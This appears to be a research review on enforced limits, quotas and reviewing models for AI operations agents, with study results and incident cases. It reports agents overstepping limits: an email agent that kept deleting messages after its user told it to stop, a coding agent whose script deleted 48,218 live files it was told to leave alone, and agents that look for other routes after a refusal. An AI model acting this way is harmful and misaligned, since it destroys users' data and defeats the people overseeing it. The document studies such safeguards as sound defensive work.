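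*AOI* (2026) criticises STRATUS for tying the agents' reasoning too closely to the execution of commands. AOI instead uses a separate executor that runs only commands on a strict list.

### AgentSpec: checking rules before an action

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for rules that software checks while an agent works. Each rule specifies an event (such as a planned action), the conditions to test, and the response if they all hold. The software can stop the agent, run a fixed substitute action, or rely on judgment by asking the user or making the model reconsider.

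Under one rule, the software checks that a target is on a list of things that may get wet before a household robot pours liquid on it. The robot can water a houseplant but must stop if the target is a laptop.

Wang and colleagues compared the robot's agent with and without such rules. Without them, it carried out dangerous instructions in nine of ten hazard categories, and in one category it completed 79 percent of them. With the rules, it completed none. The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.62 to 54.26 percent, a loss of about one in 13 of the safe tasks it completed without them.

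The test of a coding agent used 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. In total, the agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79 percent. Excluding two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the described bug, the rules flagged 91 percent. Wang and colleagues then acted as the user and allowed 58 of the flagged programs as harmless, so people still made the final decision.

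Thirty of the instructions were to delete sensitive files. The agent ran no code in any of those cases, so the deletion rule was never tested on an actual command.

The researchers wrote the rules from the benchmark's descriptions of its risks, so the results mainly show how well rules handle foreseen dangers. They also had a language model write rules from a tenth of the cases. Those rules caught 87 percent of the risky code in the remaining cases, but some matched only the configuration files named in the examples. A rule for the robot was too broad and banned all pouring, including watering plants.

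### Operations agents with restricted actions

*Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) comes closest to a test comparing limits with judgment. One version of a repair agent had full command-line access. Another could only propose seven kinds of action, such as restarting a service, diverting traffic from it or changing how many copies of it run. A small program checked each proposal's scope, rate and reversibility before running it. In a third version, another language model also reviewed the proposals.

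Bindschaedler counted an action as harmful if it made response times or errors more than 10 percent worse for over 30 seconds.

| Agent | Harm in 100 simulated incidents | Harm on a live test system |
|---|---|---|
| Full command-line access | 77 percent | 90 percent of 30 incidents |
| Seven checked actions | 24 percent | None in 30 incidents |
| Seven checked actions and a reviewing model | 4 percent | None in 50 incidents |

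The difference on the live system is too large to be chance, although with a result of none in 30, the true harm rate could still be as high as 12 percent. The simulated figures are weaker evidence because Bindschaedler calibrated the simulation to the agents' behaviour. The agents used GPT-4, so a current model with full access might do less damage.

In the simulation, the reviewing model removed most of the harm that remained under the restrictions, which suggests that the reviewer and the restrictions work well together. But no version combined full access with a reviewer, so the test can't show whether the reviewer alone would have done as well as the restrictions.

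Raising or lowering the numerical thresholds by half did not change the harm rates. The benefit therefore seems to have come from the short list of permitted actions, and the experiment provides little evidence about how well a particular quota works.

The checks were fast. For services that Kubernetes restarts quickly on its own, recovery took about 23 seconds with the agents, compared with ten without them. The language models took 13 of those 23 seconds, and the checking program took a tenth of a second.

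*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a small pilot on computer networks, found instead that a more structured set of commands made agents more reliable but didn't change how often they damaged other customers' networks. The agents gave up when they ran into trouble, and the network already kept customers separate. The pilot ran each version only four times under faults, so it could easily have missed occasional damage.

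Other systems have numerical caps more like the limits in operator tools. In *ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026), an agent can evict at most one Kubernetes pod or add at most one copy of a program per action. In a replay of 78 recorded proposals from language models, the software allowed 77 and refused one that asked to add three copies. None of the proposals exceeded the cap on evictions, so the replay didn't measure how much damage that cap would prevent.

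In *SAIR* (2026), a language model adjusts computing capacity subject to a floor and a rate limit. Each stage must keep at least one running copy, and the software waits 120 seconds between reductions but only 60 between increases. AWS's EC2 limits, by contrast, allow faster terminations than launches.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a Kubernetes admission policy that prevents agents from deleting an application or reducing it to zero copies. The paper reports no measurements of the policy. An agent could still reduce an application from 100 copies to one. The policy also covers only the agents' own accounts, so a similar rule at Railway would not have applied to the token Crane had created for himself.

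### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares a deletion quota or a capacity floor directly with a reviewer's judgment. To make that comparison, researchers could give the same agent the same tasks on identical copies of a system and randomly assign each run to one of four conditions: no protection, enforced limits, a reviewer who must approve every destructive command, or both protections.

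The tasks would have to include correct jobs that exceed the quota, because otherwise a limit that refused everything would look perfect. They should also include mistaken commands that match too many servers, and the deletion of a single vital database, which a quota would not block. The researchers would measure the objects lost by mistake, the minutes of outage, the correct jobs completed and the staff time spent.

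*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) tests caps on the number of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes, for coding agents. The researchers set the caps using separate practice tasks, and they vary independently whether software enforces a cap and whether they tell the agent about it. Some agents get a neutral sentence of the same length instead, in case any extra text changes their behaviour. A trial of deletion quotas would also need to vary enforcement and knowledge separately, since an agent that knows its quota might plan its work differently.

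The trial would also have to be large. If limits reduced harmful outcomes from 10 to 5 percent of runs, each group would need about 435 runs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Bindschaedler's live groups had 30 to 50 incidents each.

### Limits that need no understanding

Until someone runs that experiment, the case for encoded limits rests partly on argument. One argument is that they work even if the agent misunderstands the situation. A 48-hour delay on deletions through Railway's API would have protected PocketOS's data whether or not the agent knew the volume was live.

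A fixed threshold ignores context. A quota of 50 blocks the correct removal of 60 retired servers and allows the mistaken removal of 40 live ones. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey, treats the acceptable level of risk as something operators must calibrate for each system. Whoever sets the quota still has to understand the system, but can choose it in advance and without time pressure.

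A bad threshold can also be worth having if a wrong refusal does much less harm than a wrong deletion. Suppose each refusal takes an engineer 15 minutes to resolve, and the outage it might prevent would take 100 hours of work to repair. The limit then saves time overall if more than one refusal in 400 prevents such an outage. The calculation changes when the refused command is an urgent repair.

The survey also describes a budget as a fixed point at which an agent must stop, ask for help or undo its work. If refusals are rare, the person who gets the request can study it properly and supply the missing context.

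### A shared budget for many agents

Software can also check commands as fast as an agent issues them. AgentSpec's checks took less than three milliseconds on average, in tasks that lasted many seconds. People may be unable to stop an agent even when they are watching. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes the case of Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta who gave an agent access to her email in February 2026. It began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages, although she told it to stop. A quota in the email service would have limited how many messages the agent could delete or archive, without needing its cooperation.

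Fast checks don't help if each one covers only one agent. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns of actions that are safe individually but dangerous together. If each agent has its own token bucket, the limits add up, as they do for separate tools, so k agents can remove k times as many servers as one.

A budget shared by all the agents solves this. Suppose a company has 1,000 servers and lets each agent remove 25 an hour. The table shows what happens in the first hour if several agents receive the same faulty instruction, with and without a shared maximum of 100 removals.

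| Faulty agents | Servers lost with separate limits | Servers lost with a shared maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 | 300 | 100 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 100 |

If each agent has its own limit, every agent the company adds increases the number of servers it could lose, while a shared limit stays the same until someone raises it. The shared limit still allows another 100 removals each hour, so a floor of 700 servers would stop the agents after three hours.

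The software has to check the budget and deduct from it in a single step before each removal, for the same reason as with a capacity floor. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a budget that works this way. When one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent can't do more damage than the first still could, so delegation doesn't create a new allowance.

*Bounded Agents* also weights each resource from 0 to 1 by the damage its loss would cause. Deleting a test server might use a hundredth of the budget, while deleting the only live database would exceed it. This would address the weakness in simple counts that PocketOS exposed, as long as someone had given its database the right weight.

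Faulty agents can use up a shared budget that other agents need. In the example, this would take four faulty agents, because each can remove only 25 servers an hour. The company could also reserve 20 of the 100 removals for emergency repairs.

### Obedient agents and mistaken orders

Making an agent follow instructions more faithfully doesn't help when the instruction is wrong. In the 2017 S3 outage, the operator tool did exactly what the employee had typed, as a perfectly obedient agent would have.

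An authorisation check has the same weakness, because a user who gives a mistaken order has still authorised it. A capacity floor can block the order if someone types 400 instead of 40 when removing capacity.

An agent with good judgment could question the order instead. It might point out that the team normally removes 40 servers at a time, which would also catch a mistake that leaves capacity above the floor. But the agent would have to delay an instruction it could carry out, and a user who is sure of the number may confirm it anyway. Companies can use both, relying on the agent to question unusual orders and on the floor to block those that would take the service down.

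An agent may also treat a refusal as an obstacle and look for another way to finish its task. Operators should therefore place the limit in the API or on the resource, where it covers as many routes as possible, and the refusal should explain what the agent may do instead. In Bindschaedler's system, the checking program gives a reason for each refusal, such as that the plan involves a service outside the permitted group. Across 90 live incidents, the agent corrected every refused plan within three further attempts, which were safe because each went through the same checks.

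### The loss of 48,218 files

An incident reported in September 2026 shows why a limit in one tool isn't enough. The reports rest on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so the details are uncertain. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, a developer asked Claude Code to rebuild a test copy of a project. The existing script couldn't refresh the copy in place, so the agent wrote its own clean-up script.

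The test copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location on the computer. These junctions led to the developer's live files, which the agent had instructions to leave alone. The new script included a safeguard for the junctions, but the safeguard didn't protect the folders nested below them. In 103 seconds the script deleted 55,550 files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old test copy and 48,218 were live. It also destroyed the project's stored version history, and the developer had no remote backup.

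If Claude Code's own deletion tool had refused to delete more than 100 files at a time, the limit would have made no difference, because the agent needed only one command to start the script, which deleted the files directly through the operating system. *GateTruth* (2026), a chip design benchmark, describes a similar gap in its budgets for agents. Its software checks the budget only between an agent's actions, so one long action can far exceed it before the next check.

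A rule like AgentSpec's could have checked the script for deletion commands before the script ran. But deleting the old test copy was part of the job, so the rule would also have had to check where all 614 junctions led.

The operating system could have enforced a limit without analysing the script. If the script had run under an account with no permission to change the live folder, every attempt to delete a live file would have failed. A file-system quota of 8,000 deletions would also have helped. It would have left enough room for the intended clean-up of the test copy, which had 7,332 files. At the script's average speed, the quota would have stopped the deletions after about 15 seconds and saved at least 40,218 of the live files.
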